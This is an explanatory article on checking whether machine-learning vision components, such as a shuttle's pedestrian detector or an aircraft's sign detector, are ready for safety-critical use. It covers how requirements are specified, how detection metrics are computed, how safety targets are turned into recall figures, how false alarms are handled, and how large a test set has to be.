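# Checking whether a machine-learning vision component is ready for use in a safety-critical system

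## What is a readiness check, and what is the model checked against?

A readiness check is the review in which developers decide whether a trained machine-learning model meets its written requirements and may go into service. It matters most in safety-critical systems such as cars, trains, aircraft and spacecraft, where an error can injure or kill people. Suppose a company has trained a model to detect pedestrians for a driverless shuttle bus that will carry patients around a hospital site at up to 25 km/h. The team must decide whether the model is ready, given a test report showing that it found 9,810 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the test images, or 98.1%.

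To decide whether the model is ready, the team also has to know what share of pedestrians it must detect for the shuttle to be safe, whether the test images resemble the hospital site, who the 190 missed pedestrians were, and whether the tested software is the same software that will run on the shuttle. To answer these questions, the team needs a document to check the model against, and someone has to write it before the test.

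### Why ordinary software verification does not carry over

The model is the core of a perception component, the part of a system that turns sensor data into statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian, ahead, slightly to the left". The component also contains ordinary programs. One resizes and corrects the camera image before the model receives it, and another discards duplicate and low-scoring detections from the model's output. A fault in either program can make the component miss a pedestrian even if the model works correctly, so the check has to cover the whole component. NASA uses a similar decomposition, in which a system contains subsystems, an AI-based subsystem contains at least one machine-learning component, and the component contains the model. Engineers allocate the requirements to the component.

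The component's job determines how much depends on it. SAFEXPLAIN, an EU-funded research project that ended in September 2025, studied machine learning in cars, trains and satellites. Its progress report to March 2024, *Periodic Reporting for period 1* on CORDIS, the EU's portal for research results, distinguishes three cases. The software may only add safety-relevant information, it may intervene in managing safety, or it may carry out the safety function itself. If the shuttle brakes for pedestrians on the detector's output alone, the detector belongs in the third group.

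Makers of safety-critical systems normally follow the V-model. HiPEAC's *Towards functional safety management for AI-based critical systems* describes the downward side, where they move from safety goals to safety requirements and then to the design of the system, software and hardware. On the upward side, they test each level against its specification. An engineer can identify the lines of code that carry out a requirement such as "apply the brakes within 100 milliseconds of a stop signal", have a colleague review them, and run tests until every line has executed.

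None of this works well on a neural network. A contribution to *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a seminar report, states that source code review and exhaustive coverage testing, two techniques in the road-vehicle functional safety standard ISO 26262, do not apply directly to deep networks. The pedestrian detector's code is hard to review because it is a long series of multiplications and additions involving millions of learned numbers, and no group of those numbers corresponds to "detect children". Coverage testing doesn't help much either, because a single image runs through nearly every line of the code, so the first test gives almost full coverage but proves very little.

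The behaviour comes from data instead. Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains*, describe training examples as data that "implicitly specify" the intended functions, rules and constraints. People collected and labelled pictures for the shuttle; nobody at the company wrote down what a pedestrian looks like. If none of the pictures showed a person on crutches, no reviewer will find that gap by reading the program. The order of work differs too. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* contrasts the V-model with the much more iterative cycle of machine learning, in which developers manage data, choose an algorithm, train, and then verify and validate. The two older principles still apply: developers validate that the system works as intended and verify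 that it meets explicit safety requirements.

SAFEXPLAIN's project description on CORDIS adds that deep-learning software is stochastic, which clashes with deterministic pass/fail testing. Chance enters mainly during training, and Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues note that a finished network can produce the same output every time for the same input. The shuttle's detector may well be repeatable on any one test image, but the team cannot deduce its output on the next image, which differs by a shadow or a raincoat. The test can therefore only estimate how often the detector fails, so the requirement has to include a failure rate.

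### The inference requirements specification

Inference is the operation of a trained model on new inputs, as opposed to its training. The inference requirements specification is the written list of what the model must do when running. Here are sample entries for the hospital shuttle, with invented figures:

| Kind of entry | Sample |
|---|---|
| Detection performance | In each lighting condition listed under operating conditions, the component detects at least 98% of pedestrians who are 5 to 40 metres ahead and at least half visible, with at most one false detection per 100 images. |
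| Operating conditions | Roads of the hospital site; speed up to 25 km/h; daylight, or darkness with street lamps on; dry weather or light rain; pedestrians of any age, including wheelchair users. |
| Robustness | With dirt or drops on up to 5% of the lens, the share of pedestrians detected falls by no more than one percentage point. |
| Timing | The output is ready within 100 milliseconds of the camera exposure, on the bus's own computer. |
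| Output format | For each pedestrian: the corners of a box in pixels, a confidence score from 0 to 1, and the time of the image. |
| Behaviour outside the operating conditions | In thick fog, or without a camera image, the component reports "not available" within 300 milliseconds, so that the bus can stop. |

The second entry describes the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions of place, weather, light, speed and objects in which the system is meant to work. Every other entry depends on it, because requiring 98% at noon is very different from requiring 98% on an unlit road in November. A list of conditions doesn't show how they combine, so some teams also write scenarios. SAFEXPLAIN's partner exida published *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) for that purpose. A triggering condition is a circumstance that can cause unsafe behaviour even though nothing has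 broken, such as a low sun behind a pedestrian.

Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues adopt a definition of robustness that requires the system to perform its function despite abnormal inputs, such as those from a failed sensor, and unknown inputs, such as conditions that nobody specified. Unlike dirt on the lens, which is easy to write into a requirement, unspecified conditions are hard to list, which is why the table needs its last row.

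That row needs careful thought because the ODD and the training data have different boundaries. A person in a carnival costume at midday is inside the shuttle's ODD but may still be an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike the model's training data. The SAFEXPLAIN progress report on CORDIS distinguishes three reasons to distrust a prediction. The input may differ from the training data, as when a dog appears before a system trained only on people. The model may be unreliable even on familiar input, or the image may contain too little information, as when objects overlap. Only some of these cases fall outside the ODD, so a specification that covers only fog and camera failure does not address the rest.

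Requirements on the model also imply requirements on data. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), ISO/PAS 8800, the international document on AI safety in road vehicles, calls for a link in both directions between each AI safety requirement and its dataset requirements. Because the shuttle's requirement contains the words "including wheelchair users", the team must collect images of wheelchair users for training and testing. The team can also trace the link from the data back to the requirements to find any requirement that no test image covers.

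### Counting hits and misses

The team must define what counts as detecting a pedestrian before anyone can test the performance entry. Annotators draw a box around each pedestrian in the test images, and the detector outputs its own boxes. The usual rule for matching them uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For example, if an annotator's box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels further right, they share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels. Together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels, so the IoU is 0.6, which is a match if the threshold is 0.5.

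A matched box is a true positive. A box with no pedestrian to match is a false positive, and so, usually, is a second box on the same pedestrian. A pedestrian without a matching box is a false negative, or miss. Suppose a small test contains 10 pedestrians, and the detector outputs 12 boxes, of which 8 match:

- Recall, the share of real pedestrians detected: 8 / 10 = 80%
- Miss rate, the share missed: 2 / 10 = 20%
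- Precision, the share of the detector's boxes that are right: 8 / 12 ≈ 67%

If the IoU threshold is raised to 0.7 and the shifted box was one of the eight, that box no longer matches. It becomes a false positive, and the pedestrian it had matched becomes a miss. Recall drops to 70% and precision to 58%, with no change in the detector. A requirement that gives a recall without an IoU threshold is therefore incomplete. A stricter threshold is not necessarily safer, because a bus will brake for a box that is 10 pixels off. The error matters more if the system uses the box's position to work out distance.

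The team also has to set the minimum confidence score at which the component keeps a box. With a lower minimum, the component might find 9 of the 10 pedestrians but output 20 boxes, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 45%. A missed detection can lead to somebody in the road being injured, and a false one makes the bus brake unnecessarily, which can throw a standing passenger to the floor. The sample entry therefore limits both kinds of error.

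Ordinary classification has a fourth count, the true negative. A program that sorts whole images into "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian" scores one true negative for each image without a pedestrian that it sorts correctly. The count has no meaning for a detector, because a true negative would be any place where no pedestrian stood and the detector drew no box, and an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has room for about a trillion boxes. If the team counted them all, a detector that never output anything would have an accuracy of almost 100%. Teams therefore leave out accuracy and report false positives per image or per hour of driving.

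Even where accuracy makes sense as a measure, safety engineers think in very different terms. Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues contrast the 99% accuracy that counts as excellent in general AI work with the most critical safety functions, where the probability of a dangerous failure is around 10⁻⁹ per hour, or one failure in roughly 114,000 years. The performance entry therefore has to relate a share of inputs to a rate over time.

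### Where the check falls in development

SAFEXPLAIN addresses the mismatch between machine learning and the V-model with a process called AI-FSM. FSM stands for functional safety management, the systematic approach that companies already follow when they develop safety-critical systems. SAFEXPLAIN's *AI-FSM* (2024) is an annex to that approach. It keeps the V-model and adds the phases that a learned model needs, which cover data management, learning management and inference management.

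In data management, the team collects and labels images based on the specification, keeping those for training separate from those for judging the result. In learning management, the team trains candidate models and chooses between them. The team then does the first check on a development computer, testing the trained model against the performance and robustness entries.

During inference management, the team moves the model to the computer it will run on. SAFEXPLAIN's target was the NVIDIA Orin, a computer built for vehicles and robots. To make a model fast enough for such a machine, engineers commonly store its numbers with fewer digits and merge some of its calculations, which can slightly change its outputs. A pedestrian's score may fall from 0.51 to 0.49, for example, and if the cut-off is 0.50, the component no longer reports that pedestrian. The team therefore checks the model again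 after conversion. This is also the first real test of the timing entry, because measurements on a development machine don't show how fast the model will run on the bus. EASA, the EU's aviation safety regulator, includes the same two checks, before and after conversion, in its W-shaped development process.

AI-FSM is a research project's proposal, and no regulator requires companies to follow it. The progress report states that "relevant entities in the domain" assessed the lifecycle positively, but does not name them. *Alignment and complementarity between AI-FSM and ASPICE MLE* (2025) later used SAFEXPLAIN's railway demonstrator to compare AI-FSM with the machine-learning processes in ASPICE, the car industry's model for assessing how suppliers develop software. It found the two lifecycles strongly compatible at a high level, but establishing full alignment would require comparing individual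 practices and the documents that each process produces.

### The evidence and the decision

In a performance test, the team runs the component on labelled images kept out of training and compares the counts with the specification. The team does this for the whole test set and for each relevant slice, a subset of the test data that shares a property. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 pedestrians in the shuttle's test appear in images taken after dark, and the detector misses 110 of them. It also misses 80 of the 9,000 in daylight. Recall is then 98.1% overall, 99.1% in daylight and 89% after dark. The sample entry requires 98% in each lighting condition, so the detector fails the requirement after dark.

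An explainability analysis examines how the model arrives at its outputs. For camera images, it commonly produces an attribution map, or heat map, which highlights the pixels relevant to a prediction, as *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes. If the map for a detected pedestrian highlights the zebra crossing but not the person, the model may be relying on a spurious feature, something that accompanies pedestrians in the data without being part of them. A performance test will not reveal this if nearly all the test pedestrians are on crossings too. In AI-on-Demand Platform's *Moving from automated trains to autonomous trains* (2023), IKERLAN, SAFEXPLAIN's railway partner, hopes that explanations can serve as certification evidence that AI-based sensors "are properly trained and work as expected". Perez-Cerrolaza and colleagues use a definition of explainability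 that requires an explanation "in a form understandable by a human", but an understandable explanation can still misdescribe what the model computed. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes the computation accurately. The type of explanation also has to suit the task. *Output Type Before Quality* (2026) separates monitoring in operation, which needs real-time warning signals, from incident investigation, which needs an account of the fault afterwards.

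A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its main claim might be that the shuttle can share the hospital's roads with pedestrians at 25 km/h. Narrower claims support that one, and each rests on evidence or on still narrower claims. For a component that learned from data, *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) proposes that developers first argue that conventional software could hardly do the job. They then defend two claims: that they have reduced the probability of critical failures as far as reasonably practicable, and that they have correctly determined the probability that remains. The shuttle's test report is evidence mainly for the second claim, but someone must also show that the test images represent the site, that the labels are right, and that the tested version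 is the one on the shuttle. Unless all three are shown, a recall of 99.1% is weak evidence of how well the component will work on the hospital's roads.

The check can end in release, release with restrictions, or a return to development. The shuttle's detector failed after dark, so it cannot be released without restrictions. The team could restrict the ODD to daylight, provided the operator can reliably take the bus off the road at dusk. Or it could send the model back to the stage where the failure arose, which would be data management if there were too few night images, or inference management if performance dropped only after conversion. The team should not lower the after-dark requirement to 89% just because the detector achieved that figure. It must be able to justify any lower requirement from the hazards on the site, without relying on the test result.

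## How does a safety target become a number the model must meet?

The hospital shuttle's specification requires the component to detect 98% of pedestrians, a figure chosen only for illustration. A real team has to justify its figure by working backwards from the harm it wants to prevent. It decides how often the harmful event may happen, divides that allowance among the parts of the system that could cause the event, and turns the perception component's share into a score it can measure on test images. Aviation engineers have done the first two steps for decades. The last step is new, and *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) works through it for an aircraft braking aid.

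### From a hazard to a permitted failure rate

The braking aid uses a forward-facing camera to detect No Entry signs while the aircraft taxis. These signs mark restricted parts of the airport, and the system alerts the crew when the aircraft approaches one. The hazard analysis rates a missing or false alert as "minor", because the pilots are looking for the signs anyway and the system only helps if they are distracted. Civil aviation guidance allows a minor failure with a probability of up to 1 in 1,000 per flight hour.

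Every later number depends on that rating. Pai leaves out automatic braking, which could make a failure more serious. The hospital shuttle has no driver to notice a missed pedestrian, so its team could not start from such a generous allowance.

The next step uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to combinations of causes and gives each cause a probability. The alert can fail because the cockpit warning system malfunctions, because other hardware breaks, or because the braking controller does not receive a detection of the sign from the perception component. An earlier case study of the same system, which Pai corrects and extends, allowed the component 4 failures in 10,000 flights, then halved that figure because an aircraft encounters two No Entry signs per flight on average. Pai keeps the resulting figure of 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation as the limit on the probability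 that the component fails to confirm a sign that is present.

Engineers normally assign failure probabilities only to hardware, because software doesn't wear out and its faults are design errors. Pai also assigns one to the trained model, even though it is deterministic, because each kind of image reaches the camera with some frequency, so wrong answers have a long-run frequency too. That frequency depends on the operational design domain, so the same model would have a different one at a foggier airport.

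### From missed signs to missed images

The component bases its decision on 12 successive images, a number that follows from the aircraft's speed and the time available. Taxiing at 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s, the aircraft covers about 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time and another 20 metres while braking at 6 m/s². If the component has to detect signs from 85 metres away, that leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at roughly ten per second.

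The software after the model confirms a sign if the model has detected it in at least 6 of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore misses the sign when the model misses it in 7 or more. If p is the probability of a miss in one image, and the images are independent of each other, the binomial formula gives the probability of missing the sign:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 7 to 12

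C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 12 images are the missed ones. With p = 0.1, the terms are:

- 7 misses: 792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.0000468
- 8 misses: 495 × 0.1⁸ × 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.0000032
- 9 or more misses: ≈ 0.0000002

The sum is 0.00005, or 5 missed signs in 100,000, which is a quarter of the permitted 20. Pai therefore requires a miss rate of at most 0.1 per image, which is a recall of at least 0.9. Under the formula, a miss rate of about 0.124 would reach the limit. The difference between 0.1 and 0.124 leaves room for error in measuring the rate, so it also affects how many test images the team needs.

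A per-image recall of 90% is enough for this safety function because the component gets 12 images of each sign and has to detect the sign in only 6. If 5 detections were enough to confirm a sign, the formula would allow a miss rate of about 17% per image, and if 7 were required, only about 8%. The earlier case study chose 5 detections and a miss rate of up to 19%, using the Poisson distribution as an approximation. In the binomial formula, those values give about 4 missed signs in 10,000, twice the limit.

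### When misses come together

The calculation depends on the images being independent. Suppose that in one encounter in 1,000 a low sun shines into the camera, and the model misses the sign in 90% of the images from those encounters. In all other encounters, it misses the sign in 9.92% of images. The average miss rate is 0.001 × 90% + 0.999 × 9.92% = 10.0%, so the model still meets the recall requirement of 0.9.

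In the glare, however, the component almost never collects six detections, so it misses 99.9% of the signs. Encounters with glare alone cause about 10 missed signs per 10,000 encounters. The remaining encounters add 0.5 per 10,000, for a total of about 1 in 1,000, which is five times the target. This model would meet the target only if glare occurred in fewer than about 1.5 encounters in 10,000. Recall over the whole test set would hardly show the problem, because glare accounts for only 0.09 percentage points of the 10% of images missed.

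Real detectors do miss objects for many frames in a row. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) notes that standard tracking methods assume independent detections over time, although detections at nearby moments are highly correlated. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, ran detectors on public recordings of traffic. One of them, BEVFusion, which combines camera and lidar (laser ranging) data, missed a car directly ahead in the same lane for 38 successive frames, or 19 seconds. Its recall for cars on that dataset was 60%. If each frame had an independent 40% chance of a miss, the chance of 38 misses in a row would be less than one in a trillion. Kaul and colleagues count a car as missed if the detected box is more than two metres off, so some of those frames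 may contain a misplaced box.

Pai concedes that successive camera images are correlated, so the independence condition is not met. Pai defends the formula on the grounds that it only sets the requirements. The team must verify them on realistic, correlated image sequences and may not use the formula to show that the component passes. Pai adds that random behaviour lies between a model that is always right and one that is always wrong, so requirements derived from random behaviour are the tolerable worst case.

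The first part of this defence holds if the team tests the top-level requirement of at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 on whole encounters. The second part is weaker, because the glare example meets the recall requirement but still exceeds the limit on missed signs, so independent misses are not the worst case for a given recall. A recall of 0.9 is also not necessary, since a model that missed every second image of every sign would have a recall of only 0.5 but would still confirm every sign. Recall is useful for rejecting poor models early, but the evidence that the component is safe has to come from tests on whole encounters.

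One of Pai's ten requirements limits the share of missed images among the 12 in a single encounter to 0.187, the expected share plus one standard deviation. This would reveal the glare encounters, but it is hard to apply as a strict limit. Even if the images were independent, a model with exactly the permitted miss rate would exceed it in about one encounter in nine.

The requirement can also limit consecutive misses. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracking software keeps track of the vehicle through short gaps in detection, but drops it after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more lead to a crash. A team could therefore set a maximum rate for runs of 14 misses. For the shuttle, the team would have to calculate the equivalent number from the shuttle's speed and braking distance, then test the component on video of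 complete encounters with pedestrians.

### Why standard scores fit safety targets badly

Developers usually compare detectors by mean average precision (mAP). To calculate it, they vary the minimum confidence score from high to low and plot precision against recall. The area under the curve is the average precision for one class of object, such as pedestrians, and mAP is the mean over all classes. A high mAP means the detector finds many objects with few false detections across a range of minimum scores.

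The shuttle will run at only one of those settings, but the score also includes performance at the others. It also gives every object equal weight. Kaul and colleagues point out that missing a parked car 50 metres away in the next lane lowers recall as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course.

mAP also does not distinguish dangerous position errors from harmless ones. A box placed two metres too close may make the bus brake early, while one placed two metres too far away may make it brake late. Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* that standard measures of overlap and distance can give both boxes the same score. They propose a measure that checks whether the detected box covers the whole object as seen from the vehicle and whether its near side is no farther away than the object's.

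Other measures weight each object by the danger of missing it. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) scores every object by its distance, whether its path crosses the vehicle's, and the time left before a collision. According to *Object criticality for safer navigation* (2024), an object's weight is a linear combination of those three scores. "Safety-weighted recall" is the combined weight of the detected objects divided by the combined weight of all objects.

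For example, suppose the shuttle's camera sees ten pedestrians, one in front of the bus with a weight of 1 and nine on the far pavement with a weight of 0.1 each. If the detector misses only the one in front, ordinary recall is 90%, but weighted recall is 0.9 / 1.9 = 47%. If the people on the pavement had weights of 0.5, it would be 82%. The result depends heavily on the weights, which somebody has to choose and defend. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) avoids some of this difficulty by reporting a separate recall for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision. In the example, that recall is zero regardless of how many pedestrians are detected on the pavement.

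Kaul and colleagues express errors in physical units instead. For a missed object, they calculate the hardest braking that the vehicle would have needed at any moment during the miss. If an object ahead moves at constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = v² / (2 × (R − v × t))

where v is the closing speed, R the distance and t the system's reaction time, which they set at 0.3 seconds. At 25 km/h, or 6.9 m/s, the shuttle needs to brake at 1.9 m/s² for a pedestrian standing 15 metres ahead, which is comfortable. If the component misses the pedestrian until 6 metres remain, the figure is 6.2 m/s², an emergency stop. The team can compare that directly with what the brakes and the standing passengers can take.

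Kaul and colleagues found that between 65% and 93% of errors fell below their thresholds for a critical error. Their method overstates danger because it does not account for lanes or maps. On one dataset, about 90% of the missed cars it rated critical were outside the vehicle's path. They recommend the method for finding cases worth examining, but explicitly not for certification.

### Do the weighted measures predict collisions?

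In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023) put 16 lidar-based detectors into the same simulated car. The car drove 36 routes of about 1.5 km in dense traffic with each detector, and they correlated the detectors' scores with the number of collisions. A correlation of 1 would mean the number of collisions followed the score exactly.

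| Measure | Correlation with collisions |
|---|---|
| Average precision, weighted towards near objects | 0.955 |
| nuScenes Detection Score, which adds errors in position, size, direction and speed | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.903 |
| Average change in the planned route caused by detection errors | 0.770 |

Weighting by distance helped, but ordinary average precision was already a good predictor. The measure based on the car's own planning software did worse, although it seems closer to the driving task. Half of the 16 detectors were less-trained versions of the other half, and almost any score can detect such differences in quality. The researchers also used only one planner, and a planner that reacted differently to errors might change the order.

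In a separate simulation study by Liao and colleagues, mAP did much worse, with a correlation of 0.699, against 0.925 for a score that included their own safety measure. They were testing their own proposal, so independent confirmation would be valuable. Their later experiment is more persuasive. In it, they trained a driving system called SparseDrive to place boxes accurately on the side of each object nearest the vehicle. Its collision rate fell from 0.111% to 0.078%, but its standard detection score also dropped slightly, from 52.4% to 51.5%, so a team choosing by that score would have picked the version with more collisions.

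These results support using a weighted measure to choose between models, but they do not establish what score is good enough. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025), whose metric penalises missed objects in zones where a collision is possible, states that its score does not guarantee a safe system. *EPSM* (2025), which assesses object and lane detection together and accounts for the severity of possible accidents, gives the same warning. The threshold still has to come from a hazard analysis or an outside reference.

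### Human performance as the reference

People already drive in rain, frost and poor light, so their eyesight offers such a reference. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, propose that a change in an image that does not affect people's decisions should not affect the model's either. They turn this into two types of requirement:

- **Correctness-preservation:** within the range of changes that people tolerate, the model must be at least as accurate on the changed images as on the originals. Testing this requires correctly labelled images.
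- **Prediction-preservation:** within that range, the model must give the same answer before and after the change as consistently as it does when the change is minimal. Testing this requires no labels.

To find the range, Hu and colleagues needed a scale for how much an image has changed. They took an established measure of image quality that approximates human judgement and converted it to a scale from 0 (no visible loss) to 1 (all visual information lost). They used this instead of the image-editing software's settings because the same increase in brightness can ruin a bright photograph and improve a dark one.

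About 2,000 people took part online. Each image appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant then said whether it contained a car. The researchers tested eight kinds of change, including frost, blur, noise and reduced contrast, with 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each. Five people judged each image, and nobody saw two versions of the same image. The tolerated range ends where people's performance drops by a statistically significant amount. For frost, accuracy held until 0.84 on the scale, and for colour changes only until 0.48.

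Hu and colleagues then tested 13 image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. Some came close, including ResNet50, a widely used classifier that was right on 99.5% of the original images and 99.1% of those with added noise. The test also revealed faults that accuracy alone did not. One of seven models tested on images with heavy JPEG compression ranked second for preserving accuracy but last for giving consistent answers.

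The method turns "robust to frost" into a testable statement with a stated limit, which is very useful for a readiness check. But the requirement is relative to the model's own performance on clear images. A detector that finds only 60% of pedestrians in good weather passes if it also finds 60% in frost, so the team also needs an absolute requirement derived from the hazards. The limits apply only to similar images. On a second dataset with much smaller pictures, people tolerated frost only up to 0.61. The limits are also based on people who saw each photograph for a fifth of a second, which is a low standard compared with a driver who can watch the road continuously.

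*Towards Requirements Specification for Machine-learned Perception Based on Human Performance* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2020) first applied the approach to an object detector, but the 2022 experiments covered only classification. Because a detector must also find where an object is, *DecompoVision* (Hu, Marsso and colleagues, 2023) splits detection into locating objects and classifying them. Precision for detection equals precision for locating objects multiplied by precision for classifying the objects located, so each part can have its own human-based requirement. The paper compares two detectors of people with the same average precision, 0.39. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how well each requirement was met, the first detector scored 0.77 for locating and 0.84 for classifying, while the second scored 0.81 and 0.73. The second might be preferable for the shuttle, since braking for a mislabelled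 person matters less than failing to locate one.

*Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) extended the human data to 7,718 participants, 14 kinds of change and 16 categories of object. It measured performance from the untouched image to complete distortion, and no model fully matched people across that range. People responded similarly to several types of noise, but models did not. Developers could therefore reuse human results for changes that affect people similarly, but would still have to test the model on each change.

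### False alarms

The derivation so far limits only missed objects, so a component could satisfy it by reporting a pedestrian in every image. This would be unsafe because a needless stop can cause the vehicle behind to run into the shuttle, and hard braking can harm passengers, a hazard that HORIBA MIRA's *MIRA AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) also lists. Frequent false alerts also teach a pilot to ignore the real ones.

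Pai includes false confirmation of a sign in the fault tree but omits it from the calculation by assuming that nothing in view resembles a No Entry sign. Pai acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. The table shows the results without that assumption. It uses invented per-image rates, keeps the confirmation rule of 6 of 12 images, and assumes the images are independent. A lookalike is a different sign that the model sometimes mistakes for No Entry.

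| Minimum confidence score | Images of a real sign missed | Images of a lookalike wrongly detected | Real signs missed, per 10,000 | Lookalikes confirmed, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 15% | 5% | 6.7 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 15% | 0.5 | 46 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 30% | 0.005 | 1,180 |

Lowering the minimum score from 0.6 to 0.5 brings the rate of missed signs below the limit of 2 in 10,000, but the component confirms far more lookalikes. If false alarms had the same limit, none of the three settings would pass. The team would have to improve the model, change the confirmation rule, or use the hazard analysis to show that a false alarm is harmless enough to justify a looser limit.

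The comparison by Kaul and colleagues shows a similar trade-off between real detectors. On one dataset, the lidar-based system AB3DMOT detected 70% of cars and BEVFusion detected 60%. AB3DMOT had fewer critical misses (696 against 919) but more critical false alarms (4,816 against 454). Kaul and colleagues ran both at a minimum score of 0.1, which is stricter for some detectors than for others, so part of the difference may come from this setting.

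Requiring several detections removes false alarms that last only a frame or two, but not those that persist. One of AB3DMOT's phantom objects stayed about 20 metres ahead of the car for 19 seconds. Kaul and colleagues rate such errors by how much speed the vehicle would lose braking for them. In this case it was 26 km/h, nearly all of the car's speed.

The two limits also need different units. Misses should be counted per encounter, because a component can miss a pedestrian only when one is present. False alarms can happen at any time, so they should be counted per hour. The shuttle's sample specification allows one false detection per 100 images. At ten images a second, that is 360 an hour, which would make the bus undrivable if each one triggered the brakes. The team should therefore limit false alarms per hour after confirmation and missed pedestrians per encounter, using the same minimum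 score and confirmation rule for both.

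## How much test data does it take to show that the number is met?

The sign detector on the taxiing aircraft has two testable requirements: a recall of at least 0.9 per image, and at most 2 missed signs in 10,000 encounters. Suppose the model detects the sign in 92% of the test images. Its true recall, the share it would detect over years of taxiing, differs somewhat from 92% because the measured result depends on which images were tested. To demonstrate a true recall of at least 0.9, the team must show that a model with a true recall below 0.9 would have been unlikely to score 92%.

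Statisticians express this with a confidence bound. If the model detects the sign in 92 of 100 independent images, the lower 95% bound is 86%, because a model with a true recall of 86% would have a 5% chance of detecting 92 or more. If it detects the sign in 9,200 of 10,000 images, the bound is 91.5%, so only the larger test demonstrates a recall of 0.9. If the measured recall is 92%, the team needs about 650 independent images to raise the bound to 90%.

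### Two calculations for the same detector

Pai calculates the number of images with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that an average measured on n independent samples is far from the true average:

P(|measured − true| > ε) ≤ 2 × e^(−2nε²)

Here ε is the tolerated difference, δ is the permitted probability of exceeding it, and n must be at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²). Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, half the gap between the required miss rate of 0.1 and the highest tolerable rate of 0.124. This requires 26,393 independent images. A model with a measured miss rate of 0.1 would then almost certainly have a true rate below 0.112.

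Pai calls this sample size a pessimistic worst case because Hoeffding's inequality holds for any distribution. The normal approximation, which Pai mentions as an alternative, would require about 6,800 images. In both cases, the test establishes only the average miss rate per image, not the rate of missed signs. Hoeffding's inequality is impractical for the limit on missed signs because, with a tolerance of 1 in 10,000 and the same δ, it would require 380 million encounters.

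A test that allows no failures needs much less data. If the component misses a share p of signs, the probability that it misses none in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.0002, this probability falls to 5% at n = 14,977. A team that observes about 15,000 encounters without a missed sign has therefore shown, at 95% confidence, that the component misses fewer than 2 in 10,000. Engineers often use the "rule of three" as a shortcut, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at about 3/n after n trials without a failure.

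However, good components often fail such a test. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) caps both the risk of passing a bad system and the risk of rejecting a good one whose true failure rate is about half the limit. The table applies this idea to the sign detector.

| Missed signs allowed | Encounters needed for 95% confidence | Chance that a component missing 1 in 10,000 passes |
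|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 31% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 39% |
| 22 | 157,000 | 95% |

A team that wants a fair chance of passing must either build a component far better than required or collect ten times as much data.

Stricter targets soon become impossible to test directly. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) lists the failure rates allowed at each safety integrity level (SIL), a grade of required reliability for safety equipment. At SIL 3, equipment in continuous operation may fail at most once in 10 million hours. By the rule of three, showing that equipment meets this limit would take 30 million hours of operation without a failure, or about 3,400 years.

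### Counting encounters instead of images

Both calculations assume independent samples, which successive video frames are not. Statisticians correct for this with the intraclass correlation ρ, which is 0 if images from the same group are no more alike than images from different groups, and 1 if they are all equivalent. With m images in each group, n images are worth only

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026), which examines a drone-recognition benchmark, gives a measured example. Its 176 sequences come from 22 flight programs with 8 versions each. The correlation was 0.68 for one quantity and 0.83 for another, so the 176 sequences were worth about 31 and 26 independent ones. If the hospital shuttle's team had 10,000 images from 200 encounters, 50 from each, and a correlation of 0.5, it would have the equivalent of 392.

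Teams can also estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole recordings. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) does so for nuScenes, a public driving dataset whose 6,019 validation frames come from only 150 scenes of about 20 seconds. The method draws 150 scenes at random, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score from all their frames. After 2,000 repetitions, the confidence interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

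The encounter is also the unit in which harm occurs. In a simulated car-following test in *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), increasing the detection frequency reduced collisions only up to a frequency of about 75%, while the length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. *The missing link* (2021) proposes using single-frame error rates to bound the rate of dangerous error sequences, with a separate formula for each operating condition. The team would need evidence for each formula, because errors in successive frames may be linked differently in rain than in glare.

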